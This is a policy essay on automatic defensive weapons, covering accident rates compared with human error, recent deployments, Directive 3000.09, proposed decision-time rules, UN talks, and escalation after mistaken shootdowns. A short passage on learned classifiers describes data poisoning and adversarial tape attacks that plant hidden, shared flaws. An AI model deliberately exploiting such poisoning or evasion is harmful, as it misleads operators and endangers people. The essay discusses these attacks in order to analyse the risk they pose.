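An accident rate for automatic weapons means little without a rate for people in the same position. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, in which soldiers or pilots hit what they aimed at but were wrong about who it was. In Kunar province in 2011, US soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw people moving rocks on a ridge, one of them apparently with a weapon slung over the back. The people were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the US attack killed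 one and wounded four.

The same study reports that friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties in Iraq in 2003, or 17%. At most one of the 19, the F/A-18 pilot, was a Patriot victim. At Nasiriyah, US fire killed at least ten Marines when A-10 pilots attacked a company after hearing that no friendly forces were there.

This 17% is not directly comparable to Patriot's 18%, because it is a share of casualties rather than of engagements. The casualty share is high partly because Iraqi forces inflicted so few casualties, and Patriot's rate was high because it had so few missiles to stop. CNA does not say how many decisions to fire lay behind either figure, so nobody can calculate an error rate per decision. It recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target. A fair comparison would give both the same tracks and the same time, and would count the missiles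 they let through as well as the wrong shots.

CNA also suggests starting with autonomous weapons in easier settings such as air defence, where it says civilians are rare or easy to identify. That seems too optimistic. Iran Air 655, Malaysia Airlines 17 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 were shot down, killing all 764 people on board. People chose the target each time, so these cases are evidence against human judgment as well as against the idea that targets in the air are easy to tell apart.

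The shootdown of three F-15Es over Kuwait may also have been a case of human rather than automated error. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter was responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). If they are right, pilots destroyed more friendly aircraft in one morning than Patriot did in the whole 2003 invasion of Iraq.

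### Could the rate fall as numbers rise?

Wider deployment should bring some improvement. Faults will show up sooner with more weapons in use, and although a flaw shared by every copy is dangerous, it is also easier to fix because one software correction can reach them all. More radars can also observe an aircraft from several directions and compare results.

The Navy's experience in the Red Sea supports this argument. According to TWZ, analysts took about 40 days to work through the data from the first engagement there, but by January 2025 they needed about 48 hours. Specialists flew to ships to make sure software was loaded correctly, and the Navy kept updating a "Red Sea Syllabus" for crews about to deploy. People can learn too, as US and allied forces did in Afghanistan. CNA found that these forces reduced the civilian casualties they caused after 2009, with no apparent loss of effectiveness.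 They studied normal civilian activity in advance and planned operations so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure.

But if exposure rises tenfold, the accident rate must fall by 90% to keep the number of accidents constant. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate falls by 20% every time exposure doubles. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so the rate falls to 0.8^3.3, or about 48% of its original level. The number of accidents still rises nearly fivefold. The rate would have to halve with every doubling to keep the number constant.

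Better sensors also help only if their information reaches the weapon. CNA reports that in 2003 a radar aircraft was already tracking the F/A-18 as friendly, but the Patriot system had that jet listed as unknown and did not match the two tracks.

Patriot provides the best-documented evidence on whether an armed force learns from such accidents, and it is discouraging. The Army developed new software to correct faults from 2003. It also tried a larger command post, because it no longer thought two people in a van should run an engagement. In the 2006 test of these changes, Hawley saw dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost connections, and he writes that friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were "still all-too-frequent". The request to release the software mostly left out the human errors and poor training seen in the test.

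In 2013 the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, assessed a later version, which performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others. The office found that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements, the same problem it had found in tests of the two previous versions. Many of the test unit's experienced operators had also left for other units before the test began. Testers look for difficult situations, so these results do not give a wartime accident rate. But they show that ten years after the shootdowns, the Army had still not corrected one of the main weaknesses its own inquiry had identified.

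## How wider deployment differs from today's

If a navy doubled its Phalanx guns and used them the same way as before, it should expect about twice as many Phalanx accidents. The same reasoning applies to ten times as many defensive weapons worldwide only if the new weapons operate under the conditions that limited harm from the old ones.

### The case for continuity

Four conditions matter most:

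- The weapon guards a small area, such as one ship, so few friendly or civilian aircraft are within reach.
- It fires mostly at objects, such as missiles and rockets, and not at people.
- The crew switches on the automatic mode for short periods, when an attack is likely.
- An operator is on the spot and can stop the weapon, if necessary by cutting its power.

Scharre and Horowitz described most of this pattern in 2015. They concluded that rules covering weapons that have been in wide use for decades "without significant concerns" would almost certainly miss what is new about future autonomy. Scharre later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that armed forces had not widely used those weapons' automatic modes in conflicts.

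Accidents so far give the argument some support. Two people died in the four clear cases in which an automatic mode chose the target, compared with 764 in the three airliner shootdowns, in which people chose the targets. The automatic modes were rarely on, so these totals can't be compared as rates, but they fit the idea that the four conditions keep accidents small.

The continuity argument holds only while these conditions last, and Scharre and Horowitz, whose description best supports the argument, do not claim that they will. Their paper lists changes that would alter the risk, such as making the weapon mobile, letting it patrol a wide area, aiming it at people, or giving it more destructive power. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre calls today's machine-controlled fighting a very narrow domain and expects it to grow over several decades, until thousands of drones on both sides fight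 along an entire front.

One of the conditions, that the system protects only a small area, has also never held for every system. Patriot and Aegis protect wide areas, and Patriot's accidents in 2003 were much worse than any involving Phalanx.

Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), gives a different reason not to fear these weapons. He argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and is immune to stress. The frightened crew of the Vincennes was nothing like that soldier. But Heller's argument depends on sensors and software improving as he expects, and a machine that outperforms such a crew at sea may still be dangerous above a city.

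### What armed forces deployed in 2025 and 2026

#### Gun turrets in Ukraine

Sky Sentinel is a Ukrainian turret that uses AI to find and track drones and aim a 12.7 mm machine gun at them. When its developers presented it in May 2025, press reports put the price at about $150,000 and said a prototype had already shot down several Shahed attack drones. The developers thought one city would need 10 to 30 turrets. They said the turret needs very little human involvement, but it is unclear whether an operator must approve each burst.

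The gun's effective range is only about 2 km, so the turret does guard a small area. The condition it weakens is the short period of use. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities on most nights, and in one night in September 2025 it launched 810 drones, according to the Ukrainian air force. Suppose that 30 turrets around one city each spend eight hours a night in automatic mode:

30 × 8 × 365 = 87,600 hours a year

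If the 850 Phalanx guns of 2017 spent 1% of their time in automatic mode, as assumed earlier for illustration, they would total about 74,000 automatic hours a year. A single city could therefore accumulate more automatic hours than all the world's Phalanxes combined. Its turrets would also fire above houses, and a 12.7 mm bullet that misses can travel more than 6 km. The Iwo Jima accident showed the danger of hitting what is behind the target, which over a city is usually people.

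#### Interceptor drones

Ukraine also destroys drones by flying cheaper drones into them. Interceptors such as the Sting cost a few thousand dollars, and in July 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky asked manufacturers to produce at least 1,000 a day. A pilot usually steers the interceptor by video, but on some models software takes over for the last part of the approach. In late 2025 Poland and Romania began to deploy Merops, a US-made interceptor that can reportedly continue by itself when an enemy jams its communications.

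By Scharre and Horowitz's definitions, an interceptor whose pilot has chosen the target is semi-autonomous even if it homes in by itself. They distinguish such homing weapons from loitering munitions, which search an area for anything that fits a description. The difference can lie mainly in how long the weapon stays in the air. They compare two weapons that attack radars:

| | Range | Top speed | Time in the air |
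|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a US missile that someone must launch at a specific radar | 90 km | Over 1,200 km/h | About 4.5 minutes |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radars | 500 km | 185 km/h | At least 2.7 hours |

An interceptor drone that flies for 15 minutes at 250 km/h can cover about 60 km, which puts it between a homing missile and a loitering weapon. A pilot who sends it after one Shahed is using it as a homing missile. If an army instead sent it up to wait for any drone that came along, it would become a loitering weapon, and the change might need only new software. It would then guard a much larger area than a turret does, and its operator could be tens of kilometres away.

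#### Counter-drone weapons near airports and cities

Suspected drones closed Copenhagen airport for almost four hours in September 2025. In February 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, for about eight hours, reportedly because border officers had used a counter-drone laser in west Texas. In peacetime, people usually decide when to fire such weapons. A December 2025 US law allowed trained state and local police to bring down drones, so more organisations will probably operate such equipment.

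Near an airport, the rule that defences fire only at objects offers much less protection, because many of the objects carry passengers. Hostile drones are also rare there. Suppose an airport handles 21,000 flights and encounters one hostile drone a month. A system that mistakes one airliner in 10,000 for a drone would raise about two false alarms in that month, twice the number of hostile drones. The same error rate might be acceptable on a warship under attack.

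#### Armed uncrewed boats

In May 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that its uncrewed Magura boats had shot down two Russian Su-30 fighters over the Black Sea with Sidewinder missiles. Remote crews control the boats. Although the boats are also used to attack, they now carry weapons to defend themselves against the aircraft that hunt them.

An uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to disable the weapon by hand after a software fault or a cyberattack, and its remote crew has only a radio link. If the enemy jams that link, the boat either stops defending itself or continues without supervision. An owner who expects jamming has a good reason to let the boat continue unsupervised.

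#### Space-based interceptors

Golden Dome is a US plan for a nationwide missile defence. It includes interceptors in orbit that would hit long-range missiles while their engines are still burning. In May 2025 President Donald Trump said the whole system would cost $175 billion. The same month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbiting interceptors alone would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years, for enough of them to stop one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea. The US Space Force awarded its first prototype contracts in November 2025.

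These interceptors would guard a very large area. How much they would have to do without a person depends on the time available. For a rough estimate, suppose a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds, the sensors need 45 seconds to detect and track it, and an interceptor averages 6 km/s. If nobody has to approve the shot, the interceptor has 135 seconds and can reach a missile 810 km away. If a person takes 15 seconds to approve it, the range falls to 720 km.

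A circle with a radius of 720 km covers about 1.6 million km², while a shell 500 km above the earth has an area of about 593 million km². With evenly spread interceptors, having one within reach of any launch therefore takes about 593/1.63 ≈ 364 of them. The number falls with the square of the reach:

| Time for human approval | Reach | Interceptors needed for one within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 810 km | 288 |
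| 5 seconds | 780 km | 310 |
| 15 seconds | 720 km | 364 |

Real numbers would be higher, since several missiles launched together would each need an interceptor. But the table suggests that human approval would be expensive rather than impossible. Fifteen seconds adds about a quarter to the fleet. Officials have said little in public about how people would authorise these shots, and the pressure to save money will favour less time for them. (A later section deals with what such a system would do to deterrence.)

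#### Learned classifiers

Phalanx identifies targets with a few tests of speed and path that engineers wrote down. Newer systems, including several of these weapons, often use machine learning instead. Engineers train the software on many examples, and it develops its own way of telling them apart. In an April 2026 paper addressed to Congress, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considers this change more important than autonomy itself.

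ARI's main concern is that trained software can fail without warning when conditions differ from its training data. It cites Project Maven, a US programme that picks out objects in drone and satellite images. Maven's early training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the United States tried to use it to follow refugees in Ukraine in 2022, it performed poorly until its training data included images of Ukraine. Maven isn't a weapon, but a turret trained to recognise drones against a clear summer sky could have the same problem in snow.

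An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Researchers have used pieces of tape to make image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. ARI warns of data poisoning, in which an enemy alters the training data so that the software learns a mistake before deployment. Every copy would then share the flaw, and nothing would alert the operator or the system to it.

According to ARI, failures of the older systems could at least be understood afterwards. The Tornado case supports this, since the British inquiry traced the wrong label to rules that were too broad. A trained classifier may have no such rule to find, and retraining it to fix one error can introduce others.

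Patriot's fixed rules also failed in conditions that their designers had not planned for. A camera with a trained classifier can detect features that speed and path cannot show, such as a cockpit and a tail. Such a check would be worth having if it caught nine tenths of the radar's wrong labels in good visibility. The risk it adds depends largely on whether it can only block shots or can also start them. A classifier that can only block shots might wrongly stop the system from firing at an incoming missile, but it can't add a wrong engagement.

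| Deployment | Status | Degree of human control | Condition it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Sentinel turrets | Prototype in combat by May 2025 | Little, according to the developers | Short periods of use |
| Interceptor drones | Mass use in Ukraine | Pilot chooses the target, software may finish the approach | Small area, operator on the spot |
| Counter-drone weapons near airports | In use | People usually decide | Objects and not people |
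| Armed uncrewed boats | In combat | Remote crew | Operator on the spot |
| Space-based interceptors | Prototype contracts since November 2025 | Not settled in public | Small area, operator on the spot |
| Learned classifiers | In some turrets and interceptors | Varies with the weapon | None directly, but crews can no longer know the rules |

### Four trajectories

Wider deployment could take several forms, and more than one of them can happen at once.

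| Trajectory | What changes | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same | Only the number of weapons | Most orders are for crewed ships, bases and vehicles, and automatic modes stay off between attacks |
| Fewer supervisors per system | One person watches many weapons | Weapons multiply faster than trained operators, control rooms run several sites, and operators approve groups of targets |
| Wider reach and target types | Weapons cover airspace that others use, or aim at people | Permanent automatic batteries near airports, interceptors that wait for a target, and sentry guns that fire without a password |
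| Rival defences close together | Each side's weapons can hit the other's aircraft | Ranges that overlap across a border, frequent radar locks on a neighbour's aircraft, and both sides switching to automatic in the same crisis |

For tanks and warships, wider deployment could realistically mean more of the systems already in use. If a navy fits a close-in gun to every new frigate, each gun still works much as before. But even this kind of growth depends on experienced crews, which a country buying its first systems won't have.

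Human control can be lost when each person supervises more systems, even if the written rules stay the same. Suppose each turret raises 12 alerts an hour during a raid and the operator needs 30 seconds to check one. One turret takes up six minutes of the operator's hour, and ten take up all of it. Because alerts come in bunches, many will wait until it is too late. The army could still truthfully say that a person supervises every turret. A pilot still generally flies each of Ukraine's interceptor drones, but a country that wants to launch 1,000 a day has a strong reason to let one pilot handle several.

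The clearest change in the deployments of 2025 and 2026 is that the weapons reach more places. Interceptor drones, airport defences and the plans for Golden Dome all extend automatic or partly automatic weapons into places that other people use. A comparable expansion in target types would be letting sentry guns fire at people by themselves. When Boulanin and Verbruggen studied South Korea's Super aEgis II, its customers had chosen not to allow this, which shows that buyers do not always use everything a weapon can do.

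The biggest change from the past would be rival defences operating close together. In the accidents of 1989 to 2003, the weapons interfered with allies, who could share information afterwards. Two batteries 200 km apart, each with a range of 250 km, can each hit an aircraft flying directly over the other. If they belong to rivals, neither side knows the other's settings, and a false track on one side may cause a real launch that the other side's radar then detects. The section on speed covers whether this sequence would happen too fast for the people in charge to control.

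### Rules that treat defence leniently

#### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on these weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets. This exemption closely follows the conditions for continuity: a local area, objects as targets, an urgent attack and an operator in control.

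The 2023 version kept this exemption and added another for supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. These weapons no longer need the senior review. An operator must still supervise them but doesn't have to be on board. The Pentagon made this change as uncrewed vessels were becoming important.

Exempt weapons must still pass legal review and testing, and the directive requires their designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Under the 2012 definition that Scharre and Horowitz reproduce, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This standard is demanding if enforced. A battery that fires every five seconds and takes 20 seconds to stop might not meet it beside a busy air corridor.

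Interceptors in orbit would presumably fall outside the exemption and need the senior review if they could choose targets by themselves, because they are hard to describe as local defence of a base or vehicle, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. A ban on selecting people as targets does not stop an exempt weapon from shooting down a crewed aircraft, because the aircraft is an object on any ordinary reading.

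The 2023 text still appears to be in force. ARI described it as current policy in April 2026, and Lundgren and Wood take their US definition from it in a draft dated November 2026.

#### The five-second proposal

ARI wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The proposal does not cover "time-critical defensive systems". ARI also wants the Pentagon to certify AI systems before awarding a contract. Each system would need a document listing its training data, known failures and the uses it is unfit for.

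The five-second minimum comes partly from research on drivers of automated cars. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving up to about seven. A driver looking at a road has an easier task than an operator looking at radar tracks, so five seconds is probably too short for many engagements. ARI itself writes that at ten seconds or less the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. If that is right, a five-second minimum is too short to make the two modes meaningfully different.

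The paper also says that the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute. The longer figure weakens the case for a minimum decision time, because the crew had about 12 times the proposed minimum and still approved the wrong shot. ARI does accept that crews need training and a display that explains the machine's recommendation, as well as time.

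How much the exclusion for defences matters depends on which defences really lack five seconds. The distances and speeds here are illustrative:

| Threat | First seen at | Speed | Time to impact | Time left after five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sea-skimming missile | 28 km | 850 m/s | 32 s | 27 s |
| Shahed drone | 5 km | 50 m/s | 100 s | 95 s |
| Small attack drone | 200 m | 30 m/s | 7 s | 2 s |
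| Anti-tank missile | 400 m | 250 m/s | 1.6 s | None |

Vehicle protection systems plainly need the exclusion, as does a turret facing small drones at close range, but a turret defending a city against a single Shahed does not. A ship could also take five seconds to check one fast missile, although the interceptor needs part of the remaining time to fly out. Checking four missiles one after another would use 20 of the 32 seconds.

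Excluding whole systems would therefore exempt a ship's gun from the rule even when the only threat is one slow drone. A narrower exclusion would apply only in certain situations, such as when the predicted time to impact falls below a set limit or when several threats arrive together. The combat computer already calculates both. But a wrong track could also trigger the exclusion, and the false missile that Patriot detected in 2003 would have looked urgent enough to qualify.

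#### The UN talks

States negotiate about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The group's report sets out elements for a possible agreement but leaves open what legal form the agreement would take.

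Lundgren and Wood quote the UN group's definition, which covers systems that can attack "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The natural reading includes Phalanx, since it can fire without any intervention. The US definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. The UN wording is less explicit, so a government might claim that it excludes a supervised Phalanx because the operator can intervene.

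The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

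The expert group will now develop the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. A single objection can still block the next step, so a binding rule by 2028 looks unlikely unless the United States and Russia change their positions.

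Some existing defences could remain legal even under a binding agreement. The conference president said the talks would separate weapons that states can prohibit from those they can regulate. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes a similar division in the demands of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, which wants to ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. A ship's gun that fires at missiles would probably be restricted, while a sentry gun in automatic mode would be illegal.

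### Would an exemption for defence stay narrow?

The main historical warning is the landmine, a comparison Scharre explained in the Future of Life Institute interview. The laws of war permitted mines if armies marked and recorded the minefields so that someone could clear them later. Many armies scattered mines from the air instead, and millions remained after the wars ended. Much of the world eventually banned mines altogether because armies had not used them responsibly. Scharre calls it reasonable to fear that armies would misuse autonomous weapons in the same way, though he doesn't adopt the argument himself.

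Mines are cheap, nobody watches them, and they stay dangerous for decades, while a ship gun like the Phalanx has a crew and stops when someone switches it off. But an interceptor drone that costs a few thousand dollars is closer to a mine in price and numbers, and a turret that runs every night with a distant supervisor is closer to one in how people use it. The comparison with mines is weak for the defences of 2015 and gets stronger as the conditions for continuity disappear.

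An exemption can also widen without anyone breaking a rule. The Pentagon openly extended the exemption in Directive 3000.09 to uncrewed vehicles, for the understandable reason that an uncrewed vessel is as vulnerable to missiles as a crewed one. Extending it again, to the defence of cities or satellites, could seem just as sensible at the time.

Supporters of these weapons reply that a ban would leave ships and cities exposed. This is true for salvos of fast missiles, and Scharre and Horowitz also point out that automated missile defences can protect civilians. Ukraine has more reason than most countries to care about this, yet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol. Its government apparently doesn't think such rules would stop it from defending its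 cities.

The reply is strong against a total ban, but neither the ICRC nor Stop Killer Robots is asking for one. In its 2021 position, the ICRC proposed limits on the types of target, on how long and over what area a weapon operates, and on its use near civilians, as well as supervision by people who can intervene in time. The continuity argument depends on nearly the same conditions. A close-in gun on a warship meets them fairly easily. A government that wants to exempt a long-range battery beside an airport would have to explain which condition it is dropping and what replaces it, which a blanket exemption for "defence" would not require.

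## When an accidental shootdown leads to a crisis

Whether a mistaken shootdown turns into a crisis depends on how the victim's government responds. When the target is a rival's aircraft or an airliner, five things matter most:

- who was hit, and whether anyone died
- whom the victim's government blames: a machine, a crew or the other country's leaders
- whether it believes that the shot was an accident
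- how much pressure its leaders are under to answer
- whether the two sides have a way to explain themselves quickly

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Scharre says an accident with an autonomous weapon would probably not start a war, but could make a crisis much harder to defuse. The victim's leaders may feel they have to respond, because national pride is at stake and restraint might invite more attacks. The other side then has to explain that it meant no harm, when neither government trusts the other.

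During the Cuban Missile Crisis, on 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft without authorisation from Moscow, killing the pilot. According to *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), the shootdown nearly triggered US strikes on Cuban air-defence sites. President John F. Kennedy held back, but said the United States should destroy the missile sites if more aircraft came under fire. His brother Robert reportedly used the threat of such strikes to press for the settlement that ended the crisis. The officers fired on purpose, but the Soviet leadership had not chosen to attack, so it was in much the same position as a government whose air-defence battery malfunctioned.

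### What followed three airliner shootdowns

#### Iran Air 655

The United States admitted on the day of the accident that the Vincennes had shot down the airliner, and President Ronald Reagan expressed regret. Iran's leaders still thought the attack was deliberate. Their foreign minister said this at the UN Security Council, and many Iranians believe it today. US forces had sunk or damaged several Iranian vessels in April, and the Vincennes carried one of the most advanced radar systems in the world. Iran's leaders found it hard to believe that such a ship could mistake a climbing Airbus for a diving fighter. Accidents involving more capable automated defences could also be taken for deliberate attacks, because an accident seems less plausible when the weapon has a better reputation.

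Fifteen days after the shootdown, Iran announced that it accepted UN Resolution 598, a ceasefire demand it had declined for a year. Its war with Iraq stopped on 20 August. Some historians think the shootdown helped end the war by convincing Iran's leaders that the United States was about to join it openly on Iraq's side. The shootdown was probably a secondary cause. Iraq had been winning back territory since April. In a letter from that July, which became public in 2006, Ayatollah Khomeini cited his commander's estimate that Iran would need five years and far more weapons to win.

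Iran's belief that the attack was deliberate may therefore have pushed it towards peace, because it was exhausted and could not fight a second enemy. A stronger country with the same belief might have retaliated. Some investigators suspected that Iran later took revenge by ordering the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, but the only person convicted was a Libyan, and nobody has proved an Iranian role.

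The dispute lasted for years. In 1990 the Vincennes's captain received a medal for his time in command, which many Iranians took as a reward for the shootdown. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million to settle Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, but did not accept legal responsibility. Of that sum, $61.8 million was for the victims' families.

#### Flight 752

Iran denied for three days that it had shot down the Ukrainian airliner. The day after the crash, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile, and a video of the strike was already circulating. Iran then admitted shooting down the plane and blamed human error during a crisis it said the United States had caused. The denial did the most immediate damage inside Iran, where crowds protested against their leaders for lying to them.

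The confrontation with the United States did not escalate again, mainly because both governments had already begun to back down. Iran's missiles had killed no Americans, and within hours of the crash President Donald Trump said Iran appeared to be standing down. Most of the dead were Iranians or people who lived in Canada. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom had all lost citizens or residents, but none was in a military confrontation with Iran. They pursued the shootdown through legal channels and in 2023 brought a case against Iran at the International Court of Justice.

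The outcome could have been worse if the Tor crew had hit a US aircraft that night. Trump would have had to decide whether to believe the shootdown was an accident, just after Iran had deliberately fired ballistic missiles at US bases.

#### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijani Embraer 190 was approaching Grozny in southern Russia while air defences there were firing at Ukrainian drones. An explosion outside the aircraft damaged its controls. The pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, where 38 of the 67 people on board died. Press reports identified the weapon as a Pantsir-S, a Russian short-range system with guns and missiles, but the public record doesn't establish whether a person or an automatic mode selected the target. As in many of the new deployments, a battery was protecting a city from drones while airliners used the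 same airspace.

Russia's aviation authority first suggested that the aircraft had hit birds. Three days after the crash, President Vladimir Putin apologised to Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, for the fact that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, but did not say that Russia had caused it. The next day, Aliyev said publicly that Russia had shot the aircraft down by accident and then tried to cover it up. He demanded an admission of guilt, punishment for those responsible and compensation.

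Relations between Russia and Azerbaijan worsened during 2025. Azerbaijan closed a Russian cultural centre in Baku. After two Azerbaijanis died in Russian police custody in June, it arrested staff of a Russian state news outlet. On 9 October Putin finally told Aliyev, in front of cameras, that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. He promised compensation, and relations eased.

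Azerbaijan is much weaker than Russia and had little to gain from a military response, so the shootdown was never likely to lead to war. Aliyev also made demands that Russia could meet without losing anything of military value.

A prompt admission did not ensure that the victim's government believed the shootdown was an accident. The United States admitted the Vincennes shootdown on the same day, but Iran thought it was murder. Russia took 288 days to admit its shootdown, yet Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, called it unintentional within the first week. The previous relationship between the governments explains these reactions better than the speed of the admission. But Russia's cover-up during the delay became a large part of Azerbaijan's complaint.

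### Losing a drone instead of a crew

On 20 June 2019, Iran deliberately shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. The two countries disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites and then called them off. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States instead carried out a cyberattack.

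The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident could have started a wider war but did not because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's remark that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference" supports this. So does the US response when a rocket attack in Iraq killed a US contractor six months later, in December 2019. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it, and within a week of those strikes it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. However, Trump had other reasons to avoid a war in June, and a single president's decision is weak evidence of a general rule.

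#### The wargames

Lin-Greenberg tested the rule with 28 people who had military experience. He divided them at random into seven teams of three to five, each playing a US military planning cell. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down a US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally, and the team has 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read an otherwise identical scenario in which it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people on board had died.

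| | Drone lost | Crewed aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 4 | 3 |
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces to the wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |

If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes, out of seven, would be the three that lost a crewed aircraft is 1 in 35, or about 3%. Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical proof from seven games and relies more on the players' discussions, in which some who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, while an Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said the gloves were off.

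He then surveyed 158 US military officers using a similar scenario. They chose from five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft shot down was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the pilot survived. Officers therefore seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious, whether or not anyone dies.

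All the participants were reacting to an attack by a rival, so the experiments do not show how they would respond to an accident. The games may also exaggerate how readily governments retaliate. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that low stakes and short deadlines can make players more willing to take risks than real officials. In 1969 North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft, killing all 31 people on board. President Richard Nixon sent a large naval force to the area but decided against strikes.

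Two real cases fit his results better. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the shootdown. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

#### More incidents, each less dangerous

Restraint after one drone loss may not last. One of the drone teams threatened to use force if it lost another and planned to send fighter escorts with future drones. The escorts would put crews back within range of the battery that had just fired. Lin-Greenberg also expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, especially from countries with few drones.

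Drones may also make confrontations more common. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk about Lin-Greenberg's book, reports his view that leaders are more willing to use force when their own people aren't at risk. In another wargame, he found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they did not expect retaliation. If losing a drone is a tenth as likely to lead to retaliation as losing a crewed aircraft, but happens 20 times as often, drone losses would lead to twice as many retaliations.

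A growing share of the mistaken shots fired by defensive autonomous weapons will probably hit uncrewed machines, which should make each mistake less dangerous. Retaliation could also be less deadly, because if an uncrewed boat or turret shot down an aircraft, the country that lost it could destroy the weapon without killing anyone, and both governments might be able to stop there. Neither of these would help if the weapon shot down an airliner.

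### Do people forgive a machine's mistake?

Lin-Greenberg's experiments varied who was hit but not who or what fired. Research on blame suggests how people might react to a machine's mistake, although most of it is about civilian technology. *Blaming Humans and Machines*, a 2023 paper on algorithmic harm, cites earlier studies in which people blamed highly autonomous machines more than supervised ones. In an experiment in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants judged a person, a company or a robot for the same action. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the person in nearly every version, and blamed it less when the outcome was harmful than when it was harmless.

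These findings are compatible, since people could blame an autonomous machine more than a supervised one and still blame it less than a person. But in the same experiment, participants blamed the company about as much as the person. A foreign government resembles the company more than the robot, so people who excuse the weapon may still blame the government that switched it on. When soldiers hand their duties to a robot, people also tend to shift some blame from the soldiers to the manufacturer and its executives.

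*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that support for autonomous weapons depends strongly on whether people think the weapons make more mistakes than human-operated ones. An accident could therefore quickly weaken support in the country that owns the weapons.

These results are a poor guide to how the victims' country would react. Blaming a robot in a short story is very different from learning that a rival's missile battery has killed fellow citizens. People can also accept that a machine made the mistake and still want their government to retaliate to force the other side to switch the system off.

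### "The machine did it"

A leader who wants to avoid a war could use a machine's error as an explanation. If nobody on the other side chose to attack, there is less of an insult to avenge, and the victim can ask for compensation and changes to the weapon's settings. Leaders sometimes look for such explanations even when the evidence contradicts them. On the day Iran shot down the Global Hawk, Trump said he found it hard to believe the shootdown was intentional and suggested that someone "loose and stupid" had done it, although Iran's Revolutionary Guards had already claimed the attack.

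A government that shot down an aircraft on purpose could also claim it was an accident. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it is hard to show that an accident involving software was really an accident. An outsider can't see what mode an air-defense battery was in, and wreckage from the missile looks the same whether a person or a computer chose the target.

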